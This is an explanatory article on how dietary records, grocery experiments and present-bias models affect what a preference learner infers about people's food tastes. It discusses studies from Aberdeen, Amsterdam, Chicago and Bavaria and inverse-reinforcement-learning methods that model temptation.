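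Correcting for household size could make the error harder to notice. The STRIDE method would assign her 36% of the 80 biscuits, or about 29. That is close to the 24 in her diary, but both numbers are well below the 40 she ate.

Neither record shows whether she ate more than she intended. If she had planned to eat the 40 biscuits she ate, her behavior matched her intention. If she had planned to eat 20, she exceeded her plan by 20, but the excess would be 4 if calculated from the diary and 60 if calculated from the receipts.

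### Whether missing treats reveal what people wish they ate

People in Scotland under-report many foods that they might like to give up. A preference learner could therefore try treating a food diary, with its omissions, as a description of the diet its owner would prefer.

There is some evidence that keeping a food diary may change what people eat. Garden, Clark and colleagues (2018), in *Is misreporting of dietary intake by weighed food records or 24-hour recalls*, cite a survey that asked people how they would change their eating if they had to record it. About 43% expected to eat more fruit and vegetables, and 31% expected to eat fewer cakes, pastries and sweets. Other research found that people who report implausibly low energy intake also tend to report fewer cakes and biscuits, but it could not distinguish people who left cakes out of their records from people who ate fewer of them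 while keeping a record.

Garden and colleagues compared what people reported eating with what they actually ate. For 12 days, 59 adults lived in a research unit in Aberdeen, each with a personal kitchen full of familiar food. They knew that they were recording their diets on some days, but not that staff were weighing the food that disappeared from their kitchens. On average across a weighed diary and a 24-hour recall, participants under-reported milk and cream by 28%, fruit by 25%, biscuits by 14% and chocolate by 3%. Their reports of cakes and pastries were about right. These gaps probably don't show which foods participants wished to avoid, because that would mean they wanted to give up fruit more than chocolate.

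Participants recorded the biscuits in weighed diaries at the time and again from memory the next day. The diaries were close to the true amount, while the recalls fell significantly short. Someone embarrassed about biscuits could have left them out of both, so forgetting is a better explanation than embarrassment.

Garden and colleagues conclude that forgotten foods caused most of the under-reporting in recalls. Their evidence is only moderate, since differences in how much people forgot explained about 20% of the variation in error between food groups. Forgetting doesn't explain the under-reporting of milk, because participants remembered having 98% of the milk and cream by weight. They must have underestimated how much they used.

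The Aberdeen study was small, and its participants had few distractions and no chance to eat out. People may well conceal more at home, and the larger shortfalls for treats in Scotland are consistent with that. But the Scottish data also showed a slightly larger shortfall for milk than for biscuits, though milk in mixed dishes may explain part of it. In Chicago, the difference between the two diet scores was also unrelated to a questionnaire measure of participants' tendency to present themselves favorably.

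Even deliberately leaving food out of a diary would be poor evidence of what someone wants. A person who is happy eating a biscuit every evening may not want a dietitian to know. Another may want to stop but record every biscuit to keep track. A learner that treated omitted treats as unwanted and recorded ones as wanted would misread both people.

### What a preference learner can use

Purchase records are good evidence of what a household buys and how that changes. *Uncovering food purchase behaviors and their shifts using Hidden Markov Modeling* studies these changes using more than two years of LoCard purchases, and limits the sample to people who reported buying at least 40% of their household's food from the retailer. A shopping assistant could similarly be cautious about users who do most of their shopping elsewhere. It could use receipts to work out what the household is running low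 on, but it would need to ask who eats a product before inferring one person's tastes from it.

A diary helps with that question because it covers one person. But people leave some foods out more often than others, which can have a large effect on estimated preferences. In the Scottish data, people bought 2.4 times as much energy from biscuits as from fruit, but recalled eating only 1.3 times as much. If a learner crudely treated each calorie as a choice, the exponential rule with a noise scale of 1 would put biscuits 0.89 units ahead of fruit based on purchases, and 0.24 units ahead based on recalls. A learner should therefore allow that a food absent from a diary may have been eaten but not recorded, rather than assume the person turned it down.

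The two records are more useful together. A diary rarely includes what else the person could have eaten, but receipts can help show this. If someone bought carrots on Monday and recorded eating chips on Tuesday evening, they probably had carrots in the house, so choosing chips is stronger evidence of what they wanted than it would be if the fridge had been empty.

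## Choosing one meal in advance and another when it arrives

Researchers can survey people about what they plan to eat, but the answers have no consequences for the people who give them. Some researchers have instead had people choose real food several days before it arrives, and then let them choose again when the food is close at hand. The advance choice has consequences, as a purchase does, but people make it well before the food is in front of them, as they do when they form an intention.

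Someone is dynamically inconsistent if they choose one thing in advance and another when the moment comes, with the same options and no new information. A person who orders steak for Friday and switches to soup because they develop a toothache doesn't qualify, because the toothache is new information. Sprenger (2015), in *Judging Experimental Evidence on Dynamic Inconsistency*, stresses that a proper test needs people to choose on two different dates between the same rewards. Many experiments instead ask people on a single day to choose between a small reward now and a larger one later, and then between the same two rewards with both moved into the future. Someone who is impatient only when the small reward is immediate shows what Sprenger calls a hallmark of dynamic inconsistency, but hasn't reversed a choice.

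### How present bias reverses a choice

Economists usually explain these reversals by present bias, or extra weight on the present. The standard formula for the value of an option is

U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

Here u₀ is the pleasure or displeasure a person feels now, u₁ is what they feel one period later, and so on. The discount factor δ shrinks future feelings by the same proportion for each additional period of waiting. The factor β applies equally to all future periods. A person with β = 1 has no present bias, and a lower β means stronger present bias.

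Suppose eating a pastry gives someone 6 units of pleasure immediately and takes away 5 later, perhaps by spoiling dinner. Eating a piece of fruit gives them 2 units immediately and 1 later. Let β be 0.5 and δ be 1, so the person discounts the future only because of present bias.

| | Pastry | Fruit |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing in advance | 0.5 × (6 − 5) = 0.5 | 0.5 × (2 + 1) = 1.5 |
| Choosing with the food at hand | 6 − 0.5 × 5 = 3.5 | 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5 |

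When the person chooses in advance, the pleasures and later effects of both foods are all in the future, so present bias halves them all and fruit leads by 1.5 to 0.5. Once the food arrives, the pleasures count in full and only the later effects are halved, so the pastry leads by 3.5 to 2.5, even though the person has learned nothing new about either food.

This reversal requires fairly strong present bias. With the food at hand, the person picks the pastry only if 6 − 5β > 2 + β, so β must be below 2/3. Someone with β = 0.8 is also present-biased but picks fruit both times, so consistent choices don't prove that a person has no present bias.

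Ordinary impatience can't produce the reversal. Someone with no present bias (β = 1) who discounts heavily (δ = 0.5) also values the pastry at 3.5 and the fruit at 2.5 when the food is at hand. But they would have picked the pastry a week ahead too, because a longer wait shrinks both values by the same proportion. An observer who saw only the final choice couldn't tell this person from the present-biased one.

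People also differ in how well they foresee their own present bias. A naive person with β = 0.5 orders fruit and expects to eat it. A sophisticated person knows they will choose the pastry on the day, and so has a reason to want commitment, which means giving up a later option to hold oneself to an earlier choice. If a café offered to lock in the order, the sophisticated person would expect the value of the outcome to rise from 0.5 to 1.5 and might pay for this. The naive person would expect no benefit. Many people may be somewhere in between. Someone whose β is 0.5 but who believes it is 0.7 knows they have a weakness for pastries, yet still expects to choose the fruit, because 0.7 is above 2/3.

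### Swapping fruit for snacks

In a classic experiment similar to the pastry example, Read and van Leeuwen (1998, *Predicting Hunger*) offered free snacks to 200 people at banks, shops, a hospital and other workplaces in Amsterdam. Each person chose an apple, a banana or one of several chocolate bars and salty snacks, for delivery at a set time a week later. When the experimenters came back, they asked what the person would like right now and didn't mention the earlier choice.

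The published percentages imply that 101 of the 200 people chose an unhealthy snack in advance and 166 chose one on the day. Of the 99 who had first chosen fruit, 70 switched to an unhealthy snack, while only 5 of the other 101 switched to fruit. If people had been choosing erratically, far more would have switched to fruit. The shift was larger among women than among men. Many participants felt they ought to take the snack they had originally picked, and the experimenters told them they could have any snack they wanted. This may have encouraged some switching, but it applied equally to people who had first chosen an unhealthy snack.

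Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger (2020), in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice*, ran a similar test with groceries. They recruited 389 customers at two stores in low-income neighborhoods of Chicago and Los Angeles for a free home delivery program, without telling them that it was an experiment. Each customer picked ten items, worth a dollar each, from a list of 20 foods, half of them fruits and vegetables and half sweets and salty snacks. A week later, the delivery person brought the order and a tray of extra items from the same list, and unexpectedly offered up to four exchanges. Someone might swap a red pepper for a bag of Doritos, an example from Popular Science's *Pre-ordering groceries could lead to healthier choices*.

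Before the researchers introduced any commitment option, 46% of the customers exchanged at least one item. This figure combines people who had one chance to exchange with 85 people in Los Angeles who had two. At the first delivery, when the offer was a surprise, 38% made an exchange. At the second delivery, 67% of the 85 made one. By then they knew that exchanges were possible, so some may have ordered less carefully. The 38% figure is therefore probably the better estimate of how many people depart from a serious plan.

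Customers changed 203 of the 474 orders they placed without a commitment option. In 91 of those, the balance between produce and snacks stayed the same, as when someone swaps one fruit for another. Another 96, about one in five of all orders, shifted toward snacks, as present bias predicts. The other 16 shifted toward fruits and vegetables. Averaged over all the orders, the shift was small. Customers had ordered about six fruits and vegetables out of ten items, and their changes reduced that number by 0.19 and added about 59 calories, or 2%.

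The difference from Amsterdam is large, but present bias could explain some of it. The office workers were choosing a snack to eat on the spot, while much of what the grocery customers chose at the door was food for later. Those in Los Angeles reported eating about 85% of the items within three days.

Sadoff and colleagues also tested whether people with stable tastes could have made these exchanges by chance. They used a version of the exponential choice rule in which each food's utility depends on characteristics such as its fat content and whether it is a fruit or vegetable. They found that chance was a very unlikely explanation. The weight on being a fruit or vegetable fell by about a quarter from the advance choices to the immediate ones, and by about half among orders that people changed.

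### Hunger, spoiled fruit and other explanations

People may change their choice because of hunger rather than present bias, since someone who orders after lunch may be hungry when the food arrives. Read and van Leeuwen tested this by asking people to choose either just after lunch or late in the afternoon, when most would be hungry, and delivering the food at one of the same two times of day. Each of the four combinations included 50 people.

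| When ordering | When the snack arrived | Unhealthy snacks ordered | Unhealthy snacks taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 39 | 46 |
| Not hungry | Hungry | 27 | 44 |
| Hungry | Not hungry | 22 | 41 |
| Not hungry | Not hungry | 13 | 35 |

Hunger clearly affected people's choices. The Psychonomic Society's *You are not yourself when you're hungry* describes another experiment, in which ten hours without food made participants keener on smaller, sooner rewards, especially when the reward was food. But a change in hunger can't explain the whole reversal in Amsterdam. Among people who had just eaten lunch both times, the number choosing an unhealthy snack still rose from 13 to 35. However, the researchers inferred hunger from the time of day and didn't measure how hungry each person was.

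The people who were hungry both times ordered while feeling the same hunger they would feel a week later, so they had little reason to misjudge it. Read and van Leeuwen compare them to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette. Such smokers know how strong the craving is but expect to resist it later.

Momentary states like hunger also affect choices made in advance. People who ordered while hungry were about 20 percentage points more likely to pick an unhealthy snack for the following week than people who ordered after lunch. An assistant may therefore get a different plan for next week's meals if it asks its user at five in the afternoon instead of at two.

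Spoiled goods could explain some of the grocery exchanges. In Chicago, all the fruits and vegetables were perishable and none of the snacks were, so a customer who exchanged a pepper might have been avoiding a bruise rather than giving in to temptation. Sadoff and colleagues therefore used mostly perishable foods in Los Angeles, including bakery pastries and breads. Customers there gave up 0.17 of a fruit or vegetable on average, compared with 0.22 in Chicago. Perishable foods did lose some appeal by delivery, but fruits and vegetables lost appeal even after the researchers accounted for this.

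New information is harder to rule out. Brownback, Imas and Kuhn (2023), in *Time Preferences and Food Choice*, cite earlier work showing that uncertainty can also make people depart from their plans. For example, a customer might order carrots and then get a bag of them from a neighbor. News of this kind should lead to healthier exchanges about as often as unhealthy ones, so it doesn't explain why snacks gained so much. But learning that a busy week lies ahead would explain it, because a pepper takes more preparation than a bag of chips.

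In Los Angeles, Sadoff and colleagues found that customers were not noticeably more likely to make exchanges if they had become very hungry, or if they now had more children present, more trouble affording food or less money left in their food benefits. These checks covered at most 171 people, and only 57 for the benefits, so they could have missed modest effects. The researchers don't report checking how much time people had to cook.

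A love of variety could also produce a misleading pattern. Read and van Leeuwen cite research in which people choosing several snacks ahead of time overestimated how much variety they would want. A customer might fill a basket with ten different foods, as most did, and then switch to old favorites at the door. If those favorites were snacks, the switch would look like present bias. But customers in Los Angeles rated fruits and vegetables as more enjoyable than snacks with similar nutrients and shelf life, so a return to favorites should have moved the baskets toward produce. In Amsterdam, people picked only one snack each time, so they had no basket to diversify.

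Present bias is therefore the best explanation for most of the switching in Amsterdam. It probably also explains part of the shift in the grocery deliveries, but that shift was small enough that busy weeks or bruised produce could account for much of it.

### Longer delays and whole meals

In the β-δ model, preferences change mainly when the food is at hand. Ordering five days ahead rather than two shouldn't make an order much healthier, because β applies equally to both dates. Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2010), in *I'll Have the Ice Cream Soon and the Vegetables Later*, looked for such a difference in more than a million orders placed with an online grocer in 2005. They compared orders by the same customer, so the results don't simply reflect healthier eaters planning further ahead.

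For orders placed two to five days before delivery, each extra day raised the share of spending on fresh food by 0.24 percentage points, or about 37 cents on an average order of $155. The share spent on the ten most indulgent categories, which included cookies and ice cream, fell by 0.06 points, or 9 cents. Both changes are in the direction the paper's title suggests, but they are tiny. A gradual trend also fits the β-δ model less well than it fits models in which impatience fades smoothly as the delay grows.

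Next-day orders were a large exception to this trend, since they made up 74% of all orders. They contained about the same mix of foods as orders placed two days ahead, instead of being the least healthy. Milkman and colleagues suggest that people ordering for tomorrow have particular meals in mind, and that planned meals tend to be healthier than food for the pantry. They found some support for this in a survey of 230 people who imagined placing orders.

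Customers also chose how far ahead to order, which limits what we can infer from the trend. Someone who orders on Monday for Saturday may be having a calmer week than someone who orders on Friday night, and so may cook more. The measures of healthy shopping were also imperfect. The researchers asked people to rate how far each category was something one "should" buy rather than something one wants. Toothpaste and other oral hygiene products ranked highest, and laundry products were in the top ten. Even the fresh food category included baked goods, which the raters considered indulgent.

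*Present Bias in Choices over Food and Money* (Danzer and Zeidler, 2024) avoided several of these problems by having people eat what they chose straight away. At a college canteen in Bavaria, 73 students chose a free lunch for the same day and another for the following week from a menu of about 25 dishes. A week later they chose again from the same menu, without a reminder of their earlier choices. A computer then picked at random which of their choices the canteen would serve.

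Danzer and Zeidler found no dynamic inconsistency in the meal as a whole, but they did find changes in individual courses. Fruits and vegetables made up 39.3% of the main dishes that students chose in advance and 34.1% of those they chose on the day. In desserts, the share rose from 26.2% to 37.1%. The students seemed to balance a less healthy main dish with a healthier dessert. A preference learner would infer that they gave in to temptation if it tracked only main dishes, and the opposite if it tracked only desserts.

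The finding about whole meals is less firm than the study's 3,666 observations suggest. Danzer and Zeidler counted one observation each time a student could have taken a dish. Lunches averaged about three items, so most of the observations are dishes that students didn't take, and all of them come from the same 73 people. The researchers say they could have detected a change of 0.036 in the utility weight on fruits and vegetables, but their standard error of 0.126 implies that they could reliably detect only a change of about 0.35 or more. The 95% range for the change runs from about −0.28 to 0.21. The canteen data are therefore compatible with no drop and also with a drop of about 0.05, the size found in the American grocery experiments, which used a similar model.

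The design may also have reduced any reversal. The students knew they would choose again, so they had less reason to take the advance choice seriously. The researchers had also asked them not to eat for two hours before each session, so they were probably hungry both times. In Amsterdam, the reversal was smallest among people who were hungry both times, partly because so few of them had ordered fruit in advance.

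### Who asks for commitment

After the first delivery, Sadoff and colleagues let customers commit to their next order by giving up the option of making exchanges at the door. Committing was free, and 53% of customers did so at least once.

People who know they are present-biased should be the most eager to commit. But only 44% of the customers who had made exchanges chose commitment, compared with 60% of those who hadn't. The pattern appeared in both cities. When customers are grouped by whether they made exchanges at the first delivery, 22% of those who did and 40% of those who didn't chose commitment in Chicago, compared with 59% and 90% in Los Angeles.

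Sadoff and colleagues conclude that the people with the largest self-control problems may be the least aware of them. The β-δ model allows for this, since a naive person sees no benefit in commitment. A simpler explanation is that customers who had kept their original order had little use for a tray of extra food, so they lost nothing by turning it down. Those who had swapped may have liked the result and wanted the option again. The researchers acknowledge that commitment is an imperfect measure of awareness, and they didn't ask customers to predict their own behavior.

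The wording of the offer probably mattered too. In Chicago, the researchers phoned a few days before the delivery and asked whether to bring extra items. A customer might have said no just to save the driver some trouble. In Los Angeles, they asked right after the customer ordered, explained that the choice was between exchanging and sticking to the order, and said that either answer was fine. In Los Angeles, 78% chose commitment, compared with 33% in Chicago, though the customers and the foods also differed.

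Most of the people who committed hadn't been making exchanges, so the offer could do little to change what people ended up with. Based on earlier orders, Sadoff and colleagues predicted that it would increase the number of fruits and vegetables by about 1% and reduce sweets by about 2%. They estimated that the offer left about 80% of people no better or worse off. A randomized comparison in Los Angeles gave more favorable but less precise results. Customers with the offer took home 9% fewer calories. They also took home 6% more fruits and vegetables, but that increase could have been due to chance.

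In the Bavarian canteen, 52% of the students chose to be bound by their advance order. Danzer and Zeidler describe them as people who already controlled themselves, since they made up for unhealthy main dishes with healthier desserts. The students who declined also moved toward unhealthy main dishes but didn't clearly improve their desserts, and Danzer and Zeidler consider them present-biased. But the groups had only 38 and 35 members, and the differences between them in both main dishes and desserts could easily be due to chance.

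Other experiments have found the opposite, that inconsistent people are slightly more likely to want commitment. Sprenger cites one, on unpleasant tasks rather than food, in which measures of inconsistency explained only about 5% of the variation in who chose to commit. Accepting or refusing commitment is therefore a poor sign of whether someone is present-biased. If a shopping app offered to lock users' orders, a user's refusal wouldn't show that they were happy with their last-minute changes.

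Commitment may still help the people who use it. Hedrih (2026), in *Precommitment can lead to healthier food choices under stress, study finds*, describes an experiment in which stress made psychology students more likely to choose tastier but less healthy food. Letting students remove the less healthy options in advance counteracted this effect, though the final analysis included only 29 students.

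### Predicting grocery choices from choices about money

If present bias is a general trait, researchers could measure it with money and use it to predict how people shop for food. Brownback and colleagues tried this with 807 low-income shoppers across the United States. They offered each shopper a payment that grew from $50 to $63 if the shopper waited six more months. They asked once with the $50 available immediately and once with every payment delayed by a week. Shoppers who waited less when they could have cash immediately scored higher on present focus, a term the researchers prefer to "present bias" because their test can't show whether the behavior is a mistake.

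Shoppers with higher scores bought less produce, even though the score has nothing to do with food. According to their grocery receipts, shoppers who scored one standard deviation higher spent $0.50 less on fruits and vegetables per trip, about 10% of the average. They also recorded 0.23 fewer fruits and vegetables a day in their food diaries, where the average was about 2.5.

These results are weaker evidence about present bias than they first appear. About three-quarters of the shoppers gave equivalent answers to both questions. Only about 9% were more impatient when they could have the money immediately, and about 16% were more patient. The score puts these two groups at opposite ends of one scale, so the association could arise partly because the unusually patient group bought more vegetables, rather than because the present-focused group bought fewer.

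Danzer and Zeidler also gave their students choices about money, and found no present bias on average. Students who seemed more present-biased with money weren't reliably more inconsistent with food. The correlations ranged from −0.15 to 0.19, depending on how they measured healthiness, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero. With 73 students, they could easily have missed a weak relationship like the one among the American shoppers. Even if that relationship is real, a 10% difference in average spending is too small to predict which shoppers are likely to abandon their plans.

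Present focus may also affect what happens to food after people buy it. In the American data, shoppers who scored higher on present focus ate fewer fruits and vegetables relative to what they had spent on them, although this result was not significant when measured in shares of total food instead of amounts. In a nationally representative German survey, Danzer and Zeidler (2025, *Food Waste and Dynamic Inconsistency*) similarly found that more present-biased people wasted more food. They attribute this to people who buy healthy food intending to eat it, then keep putting it off until it spoils. In these households, the purchase record seems to reflect the advance choice, which people reverse later when they decide what to eat.

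## How a preference learner misreads temptation

A preference learner that relies on consumption learns mostly from choices people made with the food in front of them, when present bias matters most. The resulting error can be large. In the pastry and fruit example, someone with β = 0.5 valued the pastry at 3.5 and the fruit at 2.5 once both were on the table.

Suppose this person's choices follow the exponential rule with a noise scale of 1. The probability of taking the pastry is then

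1 / (1 + exp(−(3.5 − 2.5))) ≈ 0.73

so the person takes it about 73 times in 100. A learner that assumes consistent choice runs the rule backward, gets ln(73/27), or about 1, and concludes that the pastry is better by 1.

That is a good estimate of how strongly the pastry attracted the person at the table but a poor estimate of what the pastry is worth to them, because it counts their later feelings at only half their size. With later feelings counted in full, the pastry is worth 1 (6 units of immediate pleasure minus a later loss of 5) and the fruit is worth 3 (2 units now plus 1 later), so the pastry is worse by 2. Someone with the same tastes and noise but no present bias would take the pastry only about 12 times in 100.

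The size of the error depends on the foods as well as the person. The pastry's lead at the table is 4 − 6β, where 4 is its advantage in immediate pleasure and 6 is its disadvantage later. The learner therefore overrates the pastry by 6(1 − β), which is 3 units here. If two foods have the same later effects, the error is zero, so a child's choice between chocolate and vanilla ice cream is still good evidence. When present bias is milder, the learner ranks the foods correctly but underestimates the fruit's lead. At β = 0.8, the person takes the pastry about 31 times in 100, and the learner puts the fruit's lead at 0.8 instead of 2.

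### Why more data and random noise don't help

After 100 choices, the learner's 95% range for the pastry's lead runs from about 0.55 to 1.44. After 1,000 choices with the same split, it runs from 0.86 to 1.14. The correct value, −2, is far outside both ranges, and more data only narrows the range around the wrong value.

This can happen quickly. Suppose the learner considers only two possibilities, that the pastry is better by 1 or that the fruit is better by 2, and initially treats them as equally likely. Each pastry the person takes is about six times as probable under the first possibility, and each piece of fruit is about three times as probable under the second. After seven pastries and three pieces of fruit, the odds are about 9,000 to 1 that the pastry is better. Checking the learner's predictions wouldn't reveal the mistake, because its forecast of 73 pastries in 100 is exactly right.

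Treating the pastries as random lapses doesn't correct the error. More noise brings the shares closer to half but never pushes the better food's share below half, so the learner rates the pastry higher at any noise level. Assuming that the person is more erratic can even make the error larger, since with a noise scale of 3 the same 73 pastries imply that the pastry is better by 3.

In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans show the same problem in a simulation of procrastination. The simulated person has nine days to finish a tedious task, cares about finishing it, and puts it off until the last day. One learner assumed that the person chose optimally, apart from an unknown amount of random noise. By the sixth day of waiting, it assigned a very high probability to the person not caring about the task. When the person finally did the work, the learner attributed the whole sequence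 to noise and returned to roughly its original estimate. A second learner, which also allowed for the person discounting the future too heavily, never assigned a high probability to the person not caring.

Steinhardt and Evans also explain why predictive accuracy is a weak safeguard. If someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100, a system that assumes they enjoy boring tasks will predict 99% of their days correctly. Similarly, if someone eats plain lunches for months to lower their blood pressure, a learner that predicts their lunches may infer that they love plain food.

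Extra flexibility doesn't necessarily solve the problem when the learner has the wrong model of how people decide. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) tested a standard learner on simulated drivers with limited attention. The learner could adjust the noise, the rate of random moves, the discount rate and some additional rewards, but its best fit still missed several key features of the driving.

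### Inferring values and biases together

A learner can include the bias in its model and estimate it along with the person's values, instead of treating lapses as noise. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) does this for an imaginary person walking through a small grid of streets to find somewhere to eat. The options include a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store.

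The learner compares many possible people. Each has values for the restaurants, beliefs about which ones are open, a level of noise in their choices, and possibly a tendency to discount the future, which may be naive or sophisticated. The learner calculates how likely each person would be to take the observed walk, then raises the probability of those likely to take it and lowers that of the rest. This is joint inference, because the learner estimates values, beliefs and biases together.

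Evans and colleagues use hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies the value of anything *d* steps away by 1/(1 + kd), where a larger k means steeper discounting. Unlike in the β-δ model, a temptation grows gradually stronger as the person approaches it. Like the pastry, each restaurant has an immediate value and a delayed one.

A simplified version with one donut store shows how this affects a walk. The donut has the same values as the pastry, the cafe's meal has the same values as the fruit, and k is 1. The store is four steps away, and the cafe is one step beyond it.

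| | Donut | Cafe |
|---|---|---|
| Setting out | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| At the donut store's door | 3.50 | 1.33 |

A naive walker, whom Evans and colleagues call Alice, sets out for the cafe and ends up eating a donut. A sophisticated walker, Beth, foresees that she would do the same. If a six-step route to the cafe avoids the donut store, it is worth 0.41 to her at the start. That is less than the direct walk to the cafe would be worth if she could trust herself, but more than the donut she would otherwise eat, so she takes the detour. A seven-step route would be worth slightly less than the donut, and she wouldn't take it.

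The routes contain information that a tally of meals leaves out. In the original grid, Alice stops at the second donut store although an identical one was closer to where she started. Her route makes no sense if she wanted a donut all along, and it isn't the best way to the cafe either. The program infers that she is either very erratic or naive. If she is naive, she must value the cafe more than the donut, because she headed toward it, but not by enough to resist the donut.

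Without evidence of this kind, joint inference can't recover the right answer. Suppose it has only the 100 choices between pastry and fruit. One person might have no present bias and find the pastry better by 1. Another might have β = 0.5 and find the fruit better by 2. Both would take the pastry 73 times in 100, so a learner that started with even odds between them would still have even odds after a thousand choices. Even odds are much better than 9,000 to 1 for the wrong answer, but they don't show which food to buy. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, prove a broader limit of this kind.

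False beliefs can also explain a detour. If the noodle shop is closed, Beth may have gone the long way because she wanted noodles and thought it was open. The program includes this explanation alongside the one about temptation. A learner that assumes everyone knows the opening hours would need another reason for the walk. In an example from Steinhardt and Evans, a person walks to a closed cafe, and such a learner might infer that the person likes walking.

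### Two donuts and one detour

In one example, Evans and colleagues gave the program three walks by the same person, who ate at the donut store twice and at the vegetarian cafe once. A learner that assumes the person is time-consistent infers that they prefer donuts and treats the cafe visit as noise. The joint learner gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the cafe.

That result depends on the routes as well as the two-to-one count, because the walk to the cafe was a detour like Beth's. The probability is also not much above one half. It rises if the program assumes that very erratic behavior is unlikely, so the result depends partly on assumptions made before processing any walks.

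Evans and colleagues then asked people to judge the same walks. In the first experiment, 120 people learned that the walker knew all the facts and had previously favored the cafe. They gave the highest ratings to explanations in which Alice gave in to temptation and Beth avoided it. In a second experiment, 71 people saw one of the walks without this background and wrote their own explanations. The program and the participants agreed on the three leading explanations for each walk. This time, temptation ranked below ordinary preferences and false beliefs, such as Alice not knowing about the nearer store. Temptation ranked lower in the program because it can explain these walks only if the values of the cafe and the donut fall in a narrow range.

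In the last experiment, 54% of 50 people who saw the three walks inferred that the person preferred the cafe, close to the program's 59%. Evans and colleagues call this a majority, but a majority this small could easily be due to chance. Their stated margin of 7 points is about one standard error for a sample of 50, and a 95% range would run from about 40% to 68%. The result still counts against a rule that equates the most frequent choice with the preferred one, since under that rule everyone would answer "donuts".

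Agreement with human judges shows that the program's inferences are plausible, but it doesn't establish that they are accurate. The walker was imaginary, so nobody could ask them what they had wanted. Evans and colleagues call their work a first step and say the next priorities are more realistic settings and a better standard than human judgment.

### A method with two systems

Peysakhovich (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, explains temptation differently. In a two-system model, an impulsive process (system 1) and a reflective one (system 2) jointly produce behavior. System 1 favors one option, and system 2 can override it at a cost in effort. The cost of choosing action *a* is

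cost(a) = ψ · (r₁(a*) − r₁(a))

where r₁ is system 1's reward, a* is the action that system 1 ranks highest, and ψ sets how hard self-control is. The person picks whichever action has the highest value of r₂(a) − cost(a), where r₂ is system 2's reward.

In Peysakhovich's example, a dieter chooses between a donut and a kale smoothie. System 1's reward is 1 for the donut and 0 for the kale, while System 2's is −1 for the donut and 1 for the kale. Eating the donut takes no self-control, so its total value is −1. Drinking the kale does take self-control, which lowers its value to 1 − ψ. The dieter therefore drinks the kale only if ψ is 2 or less.

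When the dieter chooses today what to eat tomorrow, both systems discount the result, but system 1 discounts it more heavily. With discount factors γ₁ for system 1 and γ₂ for system 2, the donut is worth −γ₂ and the kale γ₂ − ψγ₁. The dieter then chooses kale if ψ is at most 2γ₂/γ₁, which is 3.3 for the values in Peysakhovich's simulation (γ₁ = 0.6 and γ₂ = 0.99). Someone with ψ = 3 would eat the donut today but commit to kale for tomorrow if they could.

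If kale and a donut are both in the fridge, this dieter will eat the donut. They know this, so they don't think it's worth paying to have kale available as well. Without the donut there is nothing to resist, and the kale is worth its full value of 1. An assistant that shops for this person would do more good by leaving donuts off the order than by adding kale to it.

Peysakhovich tested the model in a grid with one donut and one kale smoothie, setting ψ to 5. At that level, the dieter eats a donut within reach, and in the simple snack example would eat it even with one period's notice. With two periods' notice, the limit on ψ rises to about 5.4, so the dieter would choose kale. Similarly, a dieter who starts from the far corner of the grid walks around the donut to reach the kale.

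He then generated 50 noisy walks from every possible starting square and gave them to several learners, along with the true discount factors. The learner that assumed consistent choice concluded that the dieter liked donuts, because a dieter who started near the donut ate it. An assistant that relied on this learner to choose between offering a donut and offering nothing would offer the donut. The dieter would then end up with −1 instead of 0 by system 2's reward. Calling this harm depends on Peysakhovich's assumption that system 2's reward is the person's true utility. A learner that used the correct two-system model found that only system 1 liked donuts.

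### Assuming the wrong kind of person

The two-system learner must also account for what system 1 expects. Peysakhovich calls system 1 naive if it expects to get its way at every later step, and sophisticated if it anticipates system 2's later choices. These labels describe the impulsive process rather than the whole person. If system 1 is naive, passing near the donut takes effort even when the dieter is going to resist it, because system 1 still expects to eat it. The dieter therefore keeps well away. If system 1 is sophisticated, the dieter can walk past one step from the donut.

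Peysakhovich also tested learners that assumed the wrong version of system 1. A learner that assumed a sophisticated system 1 still ranked the foods correctly when the true one was naive. But a learner that assumed a naive system 1 got the preferences wrong when the true one was sophisticated, just as the consistent-choice learner had. In this one grid, the sophisticated version is the safer assumption, because a designer who wrongly assumed the naive version would again recommend donuts. Peysakhovich considers the naive version more psychologically plausible and leaves the question to experiments.

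The β-δ model leaves a similar ambiguity about what kind of person is choosing. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016) points out that naive and sophisticated people can make the same poor choice for different reasons. One person may eat a donut because they didn't expect to be tempted. Another may have made no effort to avoid the donut because they expected to give in whatever they did. A warning might help the first person, but the second already expects to give in.

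Peysakhovich and Evans and colleagues all worked with tiny simulated worlds, where there were few possible explanations for behavior and the programmers had written the rules. The calculations were still demanding. Peysakhovich found that ordinary step-by-step methods of improving an estimate got stuck on very poor answers, so he had to use a slower global search. A real supermarket has thousands of products, and its customers may not behave as either model assumes.

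### Tests on real consumption

Neither method seems to have been tested on real diets, but economists have estimated tastes and present bias together from purchase records. In *Time Inconsistency and Alcohol Sales Restrictions*, Hinnosaar (2016) used 11 years of home-scanned purchases by 5,385 American households that regularly bought beer and lived in one of ten states where shops can sell it on Sundays.

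The idea is that present-biased drinkers buy plenty of beer on Saturday for that evening but little for Sunday, because they intend to drink less the next day. On Sunday they sometimes go back for more. The scanner records only total purchases, so Hinnosaar had to separate beer for immediate drinking from beer for storage. She assumed that a household buying many other groceries was in the shop anyway, so buying beer took little extra trouble. People who expect another trip to be inconvenient have more reason to stock up, and their response to that inconvenience helps show how much they plan to drink later.

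Hinnosaar estimated that 16% of these regular buyers behaved as if they were present-biased, with a β of 0.47. They bought 52% of the group's beer, so on average each bought nearly six times as much as a consistent buyer. A learner that judged enthusiasm by quantity bought would rank them among the keenest beer lovers in the data, although their purchases are the least reliable guide to what they planned to drink.

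These figures also depend on the assumption that how convenient it is to shop on a given day is unrelated to how much the household wants beer that day. A barbecue would violate this assumption, because it makes people both fill their cart and want beer. The estimate has changed between versions of the paper. In a 2012 draft, Hinnosaar estimated that 20% of consumers were inconsistent and accounted for 64% of the beer. Nobody asked the households how much they had meant to drink, and purchases alone can't confirm that the model identified the right people.

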